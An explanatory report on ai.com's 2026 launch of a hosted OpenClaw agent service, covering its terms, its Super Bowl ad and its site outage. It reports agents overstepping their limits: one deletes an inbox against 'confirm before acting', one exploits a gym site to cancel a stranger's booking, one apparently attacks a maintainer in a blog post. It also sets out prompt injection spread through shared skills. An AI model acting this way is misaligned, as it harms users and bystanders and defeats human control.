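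OpenClaw has had ordinary software bugs too. SecurityWeek lists one that the developers fixed in January and another, disclosed in February, that let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer after a single click. It credited the project for its recent security efforts, but still called the failings the most consistent news about OpenClaw.

### When nobody is attacking

Some of the worst incidents involved no attacker. On 23 February Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete an inbox. A screenshot shows the agent running one command after another, including what it labeled a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. The user kept asking from a phone what was going on but could not stop it, and finally had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

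The instruction failed because nothing in the software enforced it. In its discussion of SOUL.md, *Core Concepts* says that a rule such as never buying anything without approval is something "the model usually follows", whereas a software setting can enforce it. OpenClaw has a setting that makes the gateway stop and ask before it runs a command. It is off by default, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. The commands in the screenshot ran without approval, so the setting was evidently off.

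The messages from the phone probably failed for a similar reason. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can hold a new message until the agent has finished its current task or pass it to the model between steps, according to its documentation from May. Either way, the message reaches the model as more text to interpret and does not itself stop the agent.

A second case, from August, is closer to the dentist example. Willison recounted that an Australian man asked his agent to book him into a morning gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the gym's booking website, canceled a stranger's booking, which nobody had asked it to do, and reported that the man had moved from fourth to third. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* calls this kind of failure "authority drift", in which an agent stretches a vague request to cover things the user never meant to permit.

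In another incident, in February, an agent apparently running on OpenClaw offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. A volunteer named Scott Shambaugh turned it down, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. This is weaker evidence because, as Willison noted, a person could easily have prompted the agent to write the post, though he thought an OpenClaw agent might do such a thing by itself.

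### What a hosted version changes

ai.com was meant for exactly the people whom experts were telling to stay away. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to use a command line. Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune* four days after the Super Bowl, quoted a researcher named Shea-Blymyer who gave the average user much the same advice. Marszalek's answer was to host the agent, meaning that ai.com would run the software on its own servers and the customer would only sign in.

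Hosting solves the setup problem because the host can do all the work in advance. In February, someone who wanted OpenClaw had to install it, arrange paid access to a language model, connect a messaging account and keep a computer running day and night. Some people bought a Mac mini just for this.

It also makes customers safer by keeping the agent off their computers. By default, OpenClaw's tools run with all of the user's permissions, so a hijacked agent can reach family photos, work files and perhaps saved passwords. A company's server holds those things only if the customer puts them there. The company can also fix a bug for every customer on the same day, check skills before offering them, and avoid leaving servers exposed. These measures would deal with most of the problems O'Reilly found.

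This only works if the company also isolates customers from one another. OpenClaw's developers did not design a gateway for strangers to share. Anyone who can message an agent can use its powers, and by default an agent can read the conversations of other agents on the same gateway. *Security trust model* therefore tells hosting companies to run an isolated gateway for each customer. Cloud companies do this routinely, but doing it for a Super Bowl audience is much more work than putting a sign-up page in front of OpenClaw.

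Hosting also has drawbacks for customers. Steinberger promoted OpenClaw with the line "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules.", but with a hosted version, a company runs the machine and holds the keys to customers' accounts. One break-in at the company could expose every customer. A hosted agent may also connect to fewer services. One of the TBPN hosts pointed out that OpenClaw on a private computer can use WhatsApp as if it were the computer's owner, while a company might have to ask Meta, which owns WhatsApp, for permission. Marszalek agreed that there were many such problems and said his team would have to resolve them "one by one".

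Prompt injection remains a risk, because the hosted agent reads the same emails with the same kind of model. The agent can also still make mistakes with permissions the customer has granted. The user in February kept OpenClaw on a separate Mac mini, but this didn't protect the inbox, because the agent had permission to delete mail from the account. An agent on ai.com's servers with the same permission could do the same damage, and the customer would have no machine at hand on which to stop it.

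A careful host can make both problems less likely. It can require approval before an agent deletes or sends anything or makes a payment, and enforce this in software rather than in the prompt. It can also have a separate agent without tools read incoming mail and pass on a summary, as OpenClaw's developers suggest. But approvals make the agent less convenient to use, and a summary can still contain a bad instruction.

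OpenClaw's developers warn that older and smaller models are easier to hijack, so a strong model is the cheapest protection for a single user. Marszalek told TBPN that users "don't really care about which model runs in the background", provided that it does the work and nobody gets at their data. But the safety of their data depends partly on which model ai.com picks, and a company paying for every call made by millions of agents would have a strong financial reason to pick a cheaper one.

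## What ai.com promised on 6 February 2026 and what its terms said

ai.com did not mention OpenClaw in its launch announcement of 6 February, or any of these risks. It offered "a private, personal AI agent" that anyone could create in 60 seconds, and that would become more capable as other people's agents learned new things. To use it, people had to accept a contract that ai.com had dated the same day. The contract leaves almost all the risk of using the agent with the customer, and it makes no provision for the feature that ai.com advertised as its main advantage.

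### "Now" and "soon"

ai.com wrote that anyone "can now" generate an agent, and that users who had picked a handle for themselves and another for their agent could do so "immediately". That was not true on the day. Further down, the same announcement put the official launch two days later, after the Super Bowl commercial, and Gizmodo found a countdown clock on the landing page.

The announcement also runs together what was on offer and what was still to come:

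| What ai.com announced | When |
|---|---|
| An agent that organizes work, sends messages, acts across apps and builds projects | "Now" |
| Free use, with paid tiers | At once, but without prices |
| Stock trading, automated workflows, calendar tasks, dating profile updates | "Soon" |
| Improvements shared across millions of agents | Later, without a date |
| Links to financial services, agent marketplaces, social networks for people and agents | Under exploration |
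| Billions of agents and a faster route to AGI | A vision |

The distinction between the tasks ai.com offered "now" and those coming "soon" is unclear. Organizing work was available "now", for example, but organizing daily tasks with a calendar was coming "soon". Perhaps ai.com had a general agent that could not yet connect to most people's accounts. The vivid examples were all on the "soon" list, but this was easy to overlook. Engadget mentioned stock trading and dating profiles as if they were available from the start.

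Each of those examples needs the cooperation of another company, such as a broker or a dating app, and ai.com named no partners. The 60 seconds therefore covered only the setup, which was believable for a hosted service. But an agent with no access to anyone's email or calendar is little more than a chatbot.

ai.com promised that its paid tiers would bring "enhanced capabilities and increased input tokens". Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure and bill for text, so paying customers' agents could read more. ai.com did not give the free tier's limits.

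### How private is a private agent?

ai.com promised that each agent would run in a dedicated environment, with the customer's data kept apart from everyone else's and encrypted with that customer's own key. Its homepage, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can* (2026), later described this as an agent "with its own computer". This is the kind of isolation that OpenClaw's developers recommend to hosting companies. If ai.com built it properly, a thief who stole one key could read only one person's files.

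The announcement does not specify who holds the encryption keys. In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, only the users' devices hold them, so the company cannot read the messages. An agent that answers email while its owner is asleep can't easily work that way, because ai.com's servers must be able to use the key to read the email in plain text. Encryption also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent decrypts the attacker's email along with all the others.

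According to its *Privacy Notice*, ai.com then passes customers' inputs to outside providers of language models, whose own terms apply. ai.com did not name these providers, so customers could not look up those terms. The agent was private in the sense that other customers could not see into it, but most people would take "private" to mean much more than that.

In the notice, ai.com promised not to train its "internal models" on customers' personal data, prompts or agent outputs. That promise does not cover outside providers, and what they may do with the text depends on the provider. ai.com also promised to permanently erase a customer's environment when the account closes. A separate *U.S. Privacy Notice* (2026), which took effect on 7 February, also ruled out using the agent's data for marketing.

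### Agents that write skills for one another

ai.com called its "key differentiating feature" the agent's ability to build whatever it lacks. Suppose an agent has never dealt with a certain clinic's booking system. It works out the steps, saves them as a skill, and the company passes the skill to every other agent on the network. The next customer of that clinic gets an agent that already knows what to do.

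People already share skills through ClawHub, which *SemaClaw* (2026) describes as a commons where one user's work becomes available to thousands of others. On ClawHub, one person decides to publish a skill and another decides to install it. ai.com would apparently automate both decisions, which is more convenient but removes two chances for someone to notice a problem.

No design, test result or outside audit of ai.com's system has come to light. However, *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the announcement, gives a detailed design for a very similar system. The researchers work for the Chinese company Alibaba and built their system for OpenClaw agents.

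SkillClaw records each session in full, including the user's request, every action the agent took, every error message and the final answer. Ma and his co-authors wanted the full record because most failures come from a wrong step, such as a badly formatted command, that does not show in the final answer. The system uploads the sessions to a central store and groups them by the skill the agent used. A language model then compares the sessions where a skill worked with those where it failed. It can rewrite the skill, create a new one, or make no change if the evidence is weak.

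At night the system tests each rewritten skill against the old version on tasks from that day, using users' idle environments. A model judges which version did better. If the new one is better, every agent has it the next morning.

The researchers tried this with eight simulated users over six days and reported that performance improved significantly. That is encouraging for ai.com's basic idea, but eight users is far fewer than the "millions of agents" in the announcement.

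Writing a useful skill is also hard. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh agent given those skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with none. Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. ai.com's agents would write skills after doing the task, which is closer to the experiment in *SkillEvolBench* (2026). In that experiment, agents that revised their skills only after failures did worse on average, and eight of the ten models scored lower. Agents that updated their skills at every opportunity gained only 0.44 points.

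The best results come from *SkillGen* (2026), a method that verifies skills as it creates them. It improved 50 of 80 test results, left 25 unchanged and made 5 worse. So agents can write useful skills, and how the developer selects and checks those skills probably matters more than how many the agents write.

### Taking the person out of the skill

A skill learned from somebody's mailbox may contain information from it. The clinic skill might include the patient's name, date of birth or reason for the visit, left in as an example. ai.com would have to remove these details reliably before sharing the skill, without having a person read each skill.

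*When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) measured how much private and identifying information remained in skills that models distilled from people's data. With GPT-5.4, the skills covered between 55 and 66 percent of this information overall, and around 90 percent of what identified a person's way of communicating. These were "persona skills", which are meant to capture a particular person, so they are close to a worst case. A skill for booking appointments should hold far less private information, but a skill for answering email in the owner's style might be nearly as revealing.

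*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes some defenses. One system scans each new skill for details of the case it came from, and withdraws the skill from search if the underlying data is later deleted. Another removes names and traces of a skill's origin before sharing it, though its developers have tested it only on simulated users. Deletion matters particularly for ai.com because it promised to erase everything when a customer leaves. If a million agents are already using a skill learned from that customer's mailbox, ai.com would need to know where the skill came from and whether it still contained anything personal.

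### How a faulty skill would spread

An agent might learn to move appointments by canceling the old one before booking the new one. This works at a clinic with free slots, but at a fully booked clinic the patient loses the old appointment without getting a new one. On a single user's computer, the mistake affects one person, but a network that shared the skill would repeat the mistake for everyone who used it.

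Testing catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a skill fails once in 10,000 uses and the company tries it 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that it will see no failures. If a million agents then use the skill once each, about 100 will fail.

A malicious skill is worse, because its author will make sure it passes SkillClaw's test, which is whether the agent completes the task and runs stably. A skill that books the appointment and also copies the mailbox to a stranger could pass. Ma and colleagues argue that their pool of skills "does not degrade over time" because only improvements get in, but this holds only for what the test measures.

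Automatic sharing would also make prompt injection far more useful to attackers. An attacker who wants to control many agents normally has to send a message to each one and trick each one separately. On a network that shares skills, the attacker might only need to trick one agent into saving the attacker's instructions as a skill, which the company would then deliver to the rest.

The usual ways to limit this are to release a new skill to a thousand agents before a million, restrict what each skill can access, keep the old version ready, and have people review anything that involves money or passwords. ai.com may have planned all of these measures, but it described none of them, and even a quick recall can't take back emails that the agents have already sent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) also treats control over how updates spread as a separate problem from writing good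 ones.

### From shared skills to AGI

ai.com gave its reasoning about AGI in one sentence, in which Marszalek described "a decentralized network of billions of agents who self-improve" and share what they learn. There is something to this. People can do vastly more than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago with much the same brains, mainly because they write things down and teach one another. A network in which no agent ever has to solve the same problem twice might build up knowledge in a similar way. It could also compound, if agents learned to write better skills for writing skills. And someone who defines AGI by the share of office work that machines can do, without asking how they do it, might count a very large library of skills as real progress.

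But the underlying language model does not change. A skill is more text for it to read, and removing the skill leaves the model as capable as before. In *SkillGen*, skills were especially useful where the model could already carry out the procedure but still had room to improve. A large library of skills also helps mostly with tasks that some agent has met before, while most definitions of AGI require handling unfamiliar ones.

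It would be easy to credit the network with improvements that had other causes. When an outside company releases a better model, every agent using it improves, whether or not the agents share anything. Marszalek's own product "just didn't click" until Anthropic released a better model. To show that sharing worked, ai.com would have to keep the model fixed, set tasks unlike any in the library, and compare agents that had the shared skills with agents that did not. If the gap kept widening as the network grew, that would be evidence for Marszalek's theory, whereas a count of agents or skills would not.

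ai.com had no near-term plan to train a better model on what its agents learn, according to TBPN Digest's *Kris Marszalek bought ai.com for $70M, turned down a $500M flip offer* (2026), a summary of his interview two days after the Super Bowl. Marszalek wanted instead to get the product to a large number of people and build a "data flywheel", in which customers' data improves the product and the better product attracts more customers. Training a better model would be a more direct way to advance AI.

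That plan is hard to reconcile with the privacy notice, under which ai.com uses a customer's data "solely to provide and maintain your isolated environment". The company also allowed itself to study anonymized technical data and overall patterns of use, which would show that many agents were failing at a certain clinic, but not why. The full record of each session would show why, but uploading those records to a central store is very hard to reconcile with "solely".

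ai.com also did not explain what it meant by "decentralized". In cryptocurrency, the word usually means that no single company is in control. At ai.com, one company would host the agents and distribute the skills, and under its terms it could close any account for any reason.

### What users agreed to

ai.com issued two versions of its terms. The *User Terms and Conditions* (2026) of 6 February name the provider as Mentat Forge Research Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. A version dated one day earlier, also called *User Terms and Conditions* (2026), names Mentat Forge, Inc., of Nevada. Both describe the service as global, but the Nevada version has clauses on American law and is presumably for American customers. The rules on responsibility and liability are nearly identical.

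The terms answer most of Engadget's question about whose models ai.com uses. The agent's output comes "in part" from other companies' language models, and ai.com describes its service as "merely a conduit" to them. The terms make the developers of those models and the user responsible for the output. This is a strange position for a company selling an agent, because customers would come to it for what it adds to the models.

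The terms also make users responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, even without their knowledge or consent. The clause seems written for stolen passwords, but it would probably also make users responsible for what an attacker did with an agent hijacked by email.

Some of the rules would be almost impossible to follow. Users have to guarantee that they have "written consent from each identifiable person in your Inputs". The privacy notice counts information from connected accounts as input, so anyone who connected a Gmail account would seem to need written consent from every person named in it. ai.com also told users to check output, with human review, "before using or sharing Output for any purpose", but an agent that sends messages by itself uses the output before anyone can review it. The terms also forbid use for "commercial, non-personal purposes", although ai.com had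 promised in its announcement to automate workflows and build projects.

ai.com limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. For anything labeled as a beta, the limit is $50, and the company warns that such features may not meet its usual security standards. The homepage carried the label "BETA" in October 2026, so the lower limit may well apply to the whole product. If an agent with access to a brokerage account lost $5,000 on a mistaken trade, a customer on the free tier could recover at most $100, or $50 under the beta limit. The general cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence or willful misconduct, or where the law forbids such limits.

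Users also agree to cover ai.com's losses and legal fees from claims that arise out of their use of the service. If an ai.com agent canceled a stranger's gym booking, as the Australian man's agent did in August, the stranger could complain to ai.com, and ai.com could bill its customer. In return, the company agrees to defend users against certain claims over patents, copyrights and trademarks, but not for beta features.

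Both versions send disputes to a private arbitrator and prevent customers from joining together in one case:

| | Singapore version | Nevada version |
|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Singapore International Arbitration Centre | American Arbitration Association |
| Governing law | Singapore | Delaware |
| Small claims court | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Opting out of arbitration | Not mentioned | Within 30 days, in writing |

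The ban on group claims may matter more than the caps. Hardly anyone will start an arbitration to recover $50, so if one faulty skill cost 100,000 customers $50 each, ai.com might never have to pay most of the $5 million. The Singapore version cites its Section 10 for details of the ban, but that section is about privacy. Section 10 of the Nevada version is about arbitration, so someone evidently adapted one text from the other without correcting the reference.

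Broad disclaimers and low caps on liability are common in consumer software, and they do not show that ai.com expected its product to fail. But they were written for software that displays information. If software can sell a user's shares, its mistakes could cause losses far above the $100 limit.

The terms and privacy notices mention skills that ai.com makes available, but not skills that one customer's agent writes for everybody else. The terms might not allow that sharing. Users own their agent's output, which would seem to include any skill it writes, and ai.com may use their input only to provide the service for the users' benefit or on their instructions. Users do give up the right to sue if other people receive similar output, so the company may be safe from lawsuits. But ai.com never asked for permission to share skills, which it had just called its key feature, and this suggests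 that the feature was not close to release.

### Mentat Forge and Crypto.com

In its announcement, ai.com called itself a new platform founded by Marszalek and said he would run both ai.com and Crypto.com. It did not say that either company owned the other, and Crypto.com is not a party to ai.com's terms. Some press coverage, however, calls ai.com a business line of Crypto.com.

Mentat Forge, Inc. applied for the American trademark on AI.COM on 3 November 2025, according to Gleanmark's *AI.COM Trademark*, an entry on a trademark search site. The application covers hosting autonomous software agents, as well as software for calendars, personal tasks and financial advice. Companies list far more in these applications than they ever sell, but the filing came three weeks before OpenClaw's first version appeared, which supports Marszalek's claim that his team was already planning an agent. In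 March 2026 the trademark office issued a preliminary refusal. One objection was that the company had to disclaim exclusive rights to part of the name, as is usual for descriptive words.

Four days after the first application, Mentat Forge applied to trademark another name, AI CASH. Gleanmark's *AI CASH Trademark* lists software for issuing, trading and storing digital currencies, which is very close to Crypto.com's business.

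The best evidence of a connection between Mentat Forge, Inc. and Crypto.com is a shared address. Mentat Forge receives its legal mail at 110 N. College Avenue, Suite 500, in Tyler, Texas. Crypto.com's American holding company listed the same suite in its *Application to organize Foris DAX National Trust Bank* (2025), a request to federal regulators for a bank charter. Foris DAX, Inc., which does business as Crypto.com, also listed it in the *Statement of Organization* (2026) it filed to register a political committee nineteen days after the Super Bowl.

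The shared suite shows that the companies have close practical ties, and perhaps the same administrative staff, but not who owns Mentat Forge. It could be a subsidiary of Crypto.com, or Marszalek could own it separately and use Crypto.com's office. Crypto.com gave regulators a chart of its ownership with the bank application, but filed it as a confidential exhibit.

Whether Crypto.com is affiliated with ai.com would matter to customers as well as to Crypto.com's shareholders. The U.S. privacy notice allows ai.com to share names, contact details, transaction histories and locations with its "affiliates", a term that usually covers companies under common ownership. If Crypto.com is an affiliate, people who signed up for a free assistant may also have given their details to a cryptocurrency exchange.

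## The Super Bowl advertisement and the site failure, 8 February 2026

ai.com's commercial aired at 9:55 p.m. Eastern time on 8 February, in the last quarter of the Super Bowl, with Seattle leading New England 22–7. It lasted 30 seconds. Two glowing objects circled each other in space and collided to form the ai.com logo, and then a line of text appeared: "AGI is coming. Get your @handle now." The California Tech's *The Frontier Myth in Motion* (2026), a review in Caltech's student newspaper, describes the objects as meteors, while afaqs!'s *AI.com launches with Super Bowl ad, signals push to mainstream AI agents* calls them orbs. The commercial also showed three sample handles, @mark, @sam and @elon, an obvious joke about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

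The trade site The Stable reported that ai.com made the commercial in-house. The commercial did not explain what ai.com was or what anyone would do with a handle. The student reviewer found it "extremely cryptic" but also one of the most intriguing of the evening. Tech Brew (2026) named it the most "head-scratching" commercial of the night.

The advertisement gave viewers a reason to hurry. Only one person can have the handle @sam, so any Sam who wanted it had to claim it before the others did. This was a clever way to make people pick up their phones, but it also meant that they would all visit the site at once.

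The measurement company Nielsen put the game's average American audience at 125.6 million, according to Associated Press' *Nielsen revises Super Bowl LX final rating to 125.6 million viewers* (2026). Nielsen first published a figure of 124.9 million, then raised it because one of its suppliers had not collected data properly from its devices that day. The audience peaked at 137.8 million in the second quarter, about two hours before ai.com's commercial aired. Some people had probably stopped watching by the time Seattle led by 15 points, so the commercial's audience may have been below the game's average.

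### $8 million, $15 million, $78 million or $85 million

NBC charged an average of $8 million for 30 seconds, and a handful of slots sold for more than $10 million, an NBC Sports executive said in WHYY's *Super Bowl commercials try to overcome tough times*. What ai.com paid is not public. Press reports nevertheless gave several figures for the cost of the launch:

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
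|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 30 seconds of airtime | NBC's average price |
| $15 million | The advertising | Apparently a joke on X |
| $78 million | The domain and the airtime | $70 million plus $8 million |
| $85 million | The domain and the advertising | $70 million plus $15 million |

The $15 million figure appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI.com's $85 million Super Bowl ad campaign falls foul as traffic crashes* (2026), which says the advertising "allegedly" cost that much. The only source it shows is an X post parodying an old credit card commercial. The post prices the domain at $70 million and a "1 minute superbowl ad" at $15 million, and calls forgetting to turn on autoscaling (the automatic addition of servers as traffic grows) "priceless". The ai.com commercial ran 30 seconds, and there is no evidence that anyone forgot to turn on autoscaling.

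*ai.com Super Bowl ad sparks traffic surge and backlash* (2026), a crypto news story that the exchange MEXC reposted, reaches "close to $85 million" differently. It adds production costs to an estimated $8 million to $10 million for the slot. That would leave at least $5 million for production. Dubach's *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* puts typical production at $1 million to $4 million before any celebrity's fee, and ai.com had no celebrity to pay.

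The $15 million figure could still be about right by accident. Dubach says NBC generally required advertisers to spend a similar amount on its other programs, such as the Winter Olympics, which would add $7 million to $10 million. With airtime and production, a commercial without a celebrity would cost between $16 million and $22 million. Pro Football Network's *How Much Do Super Bowl Commercials Cost?* (2026) describes these packages as something NBC proposed to brands, which sounds less compulsory. ai.com's contract is not public. The $78 million reported by IBTimes UK is easier to defend because the origins of both its parts are known, though it leaves out production.

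### How the site failed

Within minutes of the commercial, people on social media reported that they could not use ai.com. Tom's Hardware says that some could not reach the site at all, while others reached the sign-up page but failed to log in and had to start over. The complaints MEXC collected mention endless loading screens and gateway timeouts (error 504).

Marszalek first blamed the number of visitors. "Insane traffic levels," he wrote on X. "We prepared for scale, but not for THIS." He later wrote that the site was "hitting Google rate limits (which are at their absolute global maximum)". The company then restored the site, and people could reserve their handles.

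There is no reliable figure for how long the outage lasted. Tom's Hardware says the company "soon" restored the service, and *The AI Championship*, a review of the night's AI commercials, says the site "wasn't down long". MEXC says only that it came back "eventually". People probably also got in at different times, since a site in this state often works for only some visitors.

A website's gateway is a server that passes each visitor's request to other machines, which do work such as checking whether a handle is free. If they don't answer within a fixed time, often 30 or 60 seconds, the gateway sends the visitor error 504, a gateway timeout. So when people saw that error on ai.com, at least part of the site was still running, but the machines behind the gateway were too slow to answer. Most people who see an error reload the page, which adds to the load because the site receives a second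 request while it may still be working on the first.

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a service will accept from one customer in a given time. Google's limit mattered because the only way to create an ai.com account was a "continue with Google" button. The visitor logs in at Google, which then confirms the person's identity to the site, so Google had to handle a request for every new ai.com user. Once ai.com passed its limit, Google would refuse further requests, and those visitors would end up back at the sign-up page without an account. This explanation fits the failed sign-ups well. More servers at ai.com would not have fixed the problem, since the limit was at Google.

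The Google explanation fits the timeouts less well, because a visitor opening the front page has not yet sent Google a request. The two faults may have been connected, since any ai.com servers held up waiting for Google would have had less capacity for other visitors. Or ai.com may have had too few servers for the crowd, as Marszalek implied in his first post. Tom's Hardware found the Google explanation plausible but inferred it from the way sign-up worked, and no comment from Google has been found.

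Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 100 million viewers went to the site within one minute. That is a million people, or about 16,700 every second. Showing them all a front page is manageable, because servers around the world can hold copies of the same page. Signing them up is much harder, because the site has to identify each person and check each handle against a single shared list so that no two people get the same one. If ai.com and Google together could complete 1,000 sign-ups a second (also an assumption), signing everyone up would take almost 17 minutes, even if nobody pressed reload.

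Marszalek later attributed the disruption to factors outside the company's control. This is only partly convincing because, although ai.com could not change Google's limit, it had chosen to depend on Google alone. It could have let people register by email, or recorded the handles they wanted and confirmed their identities the next day. His phrase "absolute global maximum" suggests that Google had raised ai.com's limit as far as it would go. If that happened before the game, the company knew about the limit and went ahead without another way to register. Tom's Hardware called the lack of any backup "arguably inexcusable" for a business that had spent $70 million on its domain name.

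### Coinbase in 2022 and Salesforce in 2026

Marszalek also had a precedent to learn from in the 2022 Super Bowl, when Crypto.com and its rival Coinbase both advertised. Coinbase showed a QR code bouncing around a black screen for 60 seconds, which led to a page offering new customers $15 in bitcoin. Smith (2022) reports in *Coinbase briefly struggles to handle more traffic than it's 'ever encountered'* that the company had to "throttle traffic for a few minutes", meaning that it deliberately let in fewer people. Coinbase was running normally again the same evening.

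Dubach reports that Coinbase's page received more than 20 million hits in one minute. A hit is usually a single request, and one visit can produce many because the browser loads each image and script separately. If each visit produced 20 hits, 20 million hits would mean a million people, or roughly 1% of that year's audience. It is therefore plausible to assume 1% for ai.com.

Salesforce, the business software company, had a milder problem than ai.com that night. Its commercial with the YouTuber MrBeast offered $1 million to the first person to solve a puzzle. People had to register online to take part, and Government Technology's *Did Super Bowl ads cause tech glitches for their advertisers?* reports that many waited a long time for their registration emails. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said 53 million people had visited the campaign's page. A late email still works when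 it arrives, but some people whose login fails won't come back to try again.

All three companies treated the overload as good news to some extent. Salesforce called its commercial a win, Coinbase boasted of record traffic, and Marszalek added three fire emojis to his post. But Coinbase already had an exchange that people could use as soon as they reached the site, and downloads of its app rose 309% in a week. Still, the crypto market collapsed later in the year, and Coinbase laid off 18% of its staff.

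### Nine times the median

The day after the game, the advertising measurement firm EDO ranked ai.com's commercial first among the broadcast's commercials. EDO's *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay's Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026) reports that the commercial drew 9.1 times the engagement of the median commercial during the game. Engagement means online activity, such as searches for the brand and visits to its website, that exceeds the usual level immediately after a commercial airs and that EDO therefore attributes to the commercial.

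ai.com scored 910. The trailer for the film *Minions & Monsters* came second with 909, which is effectively a tie, especially as EDO called the data preliminary. Some accounts say ai.com got 9.1 times the "average", and EDO's own ranking page uses that word once. But a few very high scores pull the average well above the median. The mean of the 98 scores in EDO's *Every Super Bowl 2026 Ad* (2026) is about 140, so ai.com got about 6.5 times the mean.

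It was a crowded year for AI. EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* (2026) counts seven AI platforms among the advertisers, compared with only ChatGPT the year before. Other companies also advertised products that use AI. ai.com scored more than three times as high as any of them:

| Product advertised | EDO score |
|---|---|
| ai.com | 910 |
| Anthropic's Claude, two commercials | 280 and 279 |
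| Salesforce's Slackbot | 271 |
| Genspark, shown twice | 255 and 115 |
| Meta's AI glasses, two commercials | 224 and 111 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 187 |
| Base44 | 161 |
| Amazon's Alexa+ | 85 |
| Google's Gemini | 81 |
| Microsoft's Copilot | 18 |

This was a success for the commercial. The mystery and the rush for handles evidently got people to look up ai.com, and the name was easy to remember. Curious viewers also had nowhere else to look, while most people watching a Gemini commercial already knew what Google was.

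The score is much weaker evidence about the business. It is a ratio, so it cannot be converted into a number of visitors. Benioff's count of 53 million visitors corresponds to a score of only 271, although his count may cover more than the minutes after the commercial. The score also does not measure whether people signed up or liked what they found. Somebody who saw error 504 and then searched for "ai.com down" would probably have counted as engaged, so the outage may have raised the score.

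EDO calls the behavior it measures a "proven predictor" of future sales. That may well be true of products people can buy the next day, such as potato chips, but ai.com had no finished product to sell.

According to MEXC, Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, which reviews Super Bowl advertising every year, judged the commercial "ineffective", mainly because it did not make clear what the new product was good for. Tech Brew reports that Kellogg's top choice was the Gemini commercial, in which a family uses AI to imagine its new home. EDO had put Gemini below the median. The two rankings are compatible, since a commercial can explain a product well without prompting online searches. The ai.com commercial prompted searches but did not explain the product well.

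Some figures for Claude are closer to actual use. Ben's Bites' *BNP Paribas analysis* cites a CNBC report that visits to Anthropic's site rose 6.5% after its commercial and daily users rose 11%. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, estimates that downloads of the Claude app rose from 62,000 a day to 225,000. They had already reached 116,000 before the game, while Anthropic was teasing the commercial on social media. Claude's score was less than a third of ai.com's, but the people its commercial attracted could start using the product that night.

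Traffic of this kind also tends to fade quickly. Dubach cites an analysis by the web measurement firm Similarweb, which found that Super Bowl advertisers' traffic was on average only about 1% higher over the 28 days after the game. To gain much from a single evening, ai.com needed to give visitors a reason to return.

### A handle and a request for a card

People who got through the sign-up could choose two handles, one for themselves and one for their future agent. The site also asked for a payment card. They then joined a queue because no agent was available yet, although ai.com had announced two days earlier that anyone "can now" generate one. Jamey Tucker, who covers consumer technology, called ai.com "more of a promise than a product" in an analysis for the local television station WRDW, quoted by MEXC.

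It was odd for a free service to ask for a card before granting access. The company said it used the card to check that users were human. Such a check is sensible because short handles may become valuable, and without it somebody could write a program to grab thousands of them in the first hour. Cards are harder to get in bulk than email addresses.

But the card check was a lot to ask of people who had just watched the site fail. They had to give their card details to a company most of them had never heard of, for a product they could not see and the commercial had not explained. The check also excluded anyone without a card. Having a card on file would make it easier to sell the paid tiers later, but that does not show that the company intended this.

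The company responded to the broader complaint that there was nothing to use by saying that this was an early beta, a release of an unfinished product. That response would better fit a complaint about bugs in an agent, because a beta normally gives people something to try, and the general public could try only the reservation form. A company testing an unfinished product also usually starts with a small group, and has little reason to invite 125 million people on the first day.

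A better defense of the timing is that the Super Bowl happens once a year, and a rival with a finished agent could have taken the public's attention by the next one. Handles also cost ai.com almost nothing to give away, and each one gave the company a person to contact when the agents were ready. On that view, the commercial advertised a waiting list, and it worked. Tucker was more critical of the strategy, saying that technology companies use such moments to create a fear of missing out, so that people "act first and ask questions later".

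*The AI Championship* criticised the outage itself, arguing that even a site with only a logo has to stay up after a Super Bowl commercial. IBTimes UK's main objection was to the product. It pointed out that OpenClaw is free and concluded that "a domain name and a Super Bowl ad aren't a product". That is a little unfair, since a good hosted version of free software can be worth paying for, but on 8 February nobody outside the company could tell whether ai.com had one.

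The outage did less lasting damage to ai.com than the lack of an agent for people to use. Coinbase's site had also failed, but people were using it a few minutes later. When Willison made his "vaporware" remark a week after the game, ai.com's site was working but still offered no agent.

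## From the waiting list to "stealth mode", February to December 2026

Two days after the Super Bowl, Marszalek gave TBPN a new rollout date. He said that about 300,000 people had signed up and that ai.com would start rolling out agents to them "tomorrow", 11 February. Neither he nor the company is known to have given a firm date since. No account by anyone who received a working agent has come to light from that week or the ten months that followed.

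### What 300,000 sign-ups were worth

Marszalek's figure of 300,000 sign-ups is also the only known user number for ai.com. That is about one sign-up for every 420 people in the game's average audience. If the airtime cost $8 million, NBC's average price, ai.com paid about $27 per sign-up, or about $260 including the price of the domain.

The outage presumably turned many people away, so the commercial may have persuaded more viewers than the 300,000 Marszalek counted. But he did not specify whether he was counting everyone who logged in with Google or only those who also passed the card check. Some of the 300,000 probably wanted a short username more than an assistant.

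If ai.com charged $20 a month and 5% of the people on the list paid (both are assumptions), it would have 15,000 subscribers paying $3.6 million a year in total. At that rate, the domain alone would take more than 19 years to pay off. On these assumptions, the list was far too small to support the business by itself. Marszalek had a much larger market in mind. He told TBPN that four billion people would have a personal assistant acting as "chief of staff" for their entire lives.

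To get there, he planned to give the product to the people on the list and "very quickly iterate", changing it repeatedly based on how they used it. This is a sensible way to develop a consumer product, but it can't begin until people have the product.

### After 11 February

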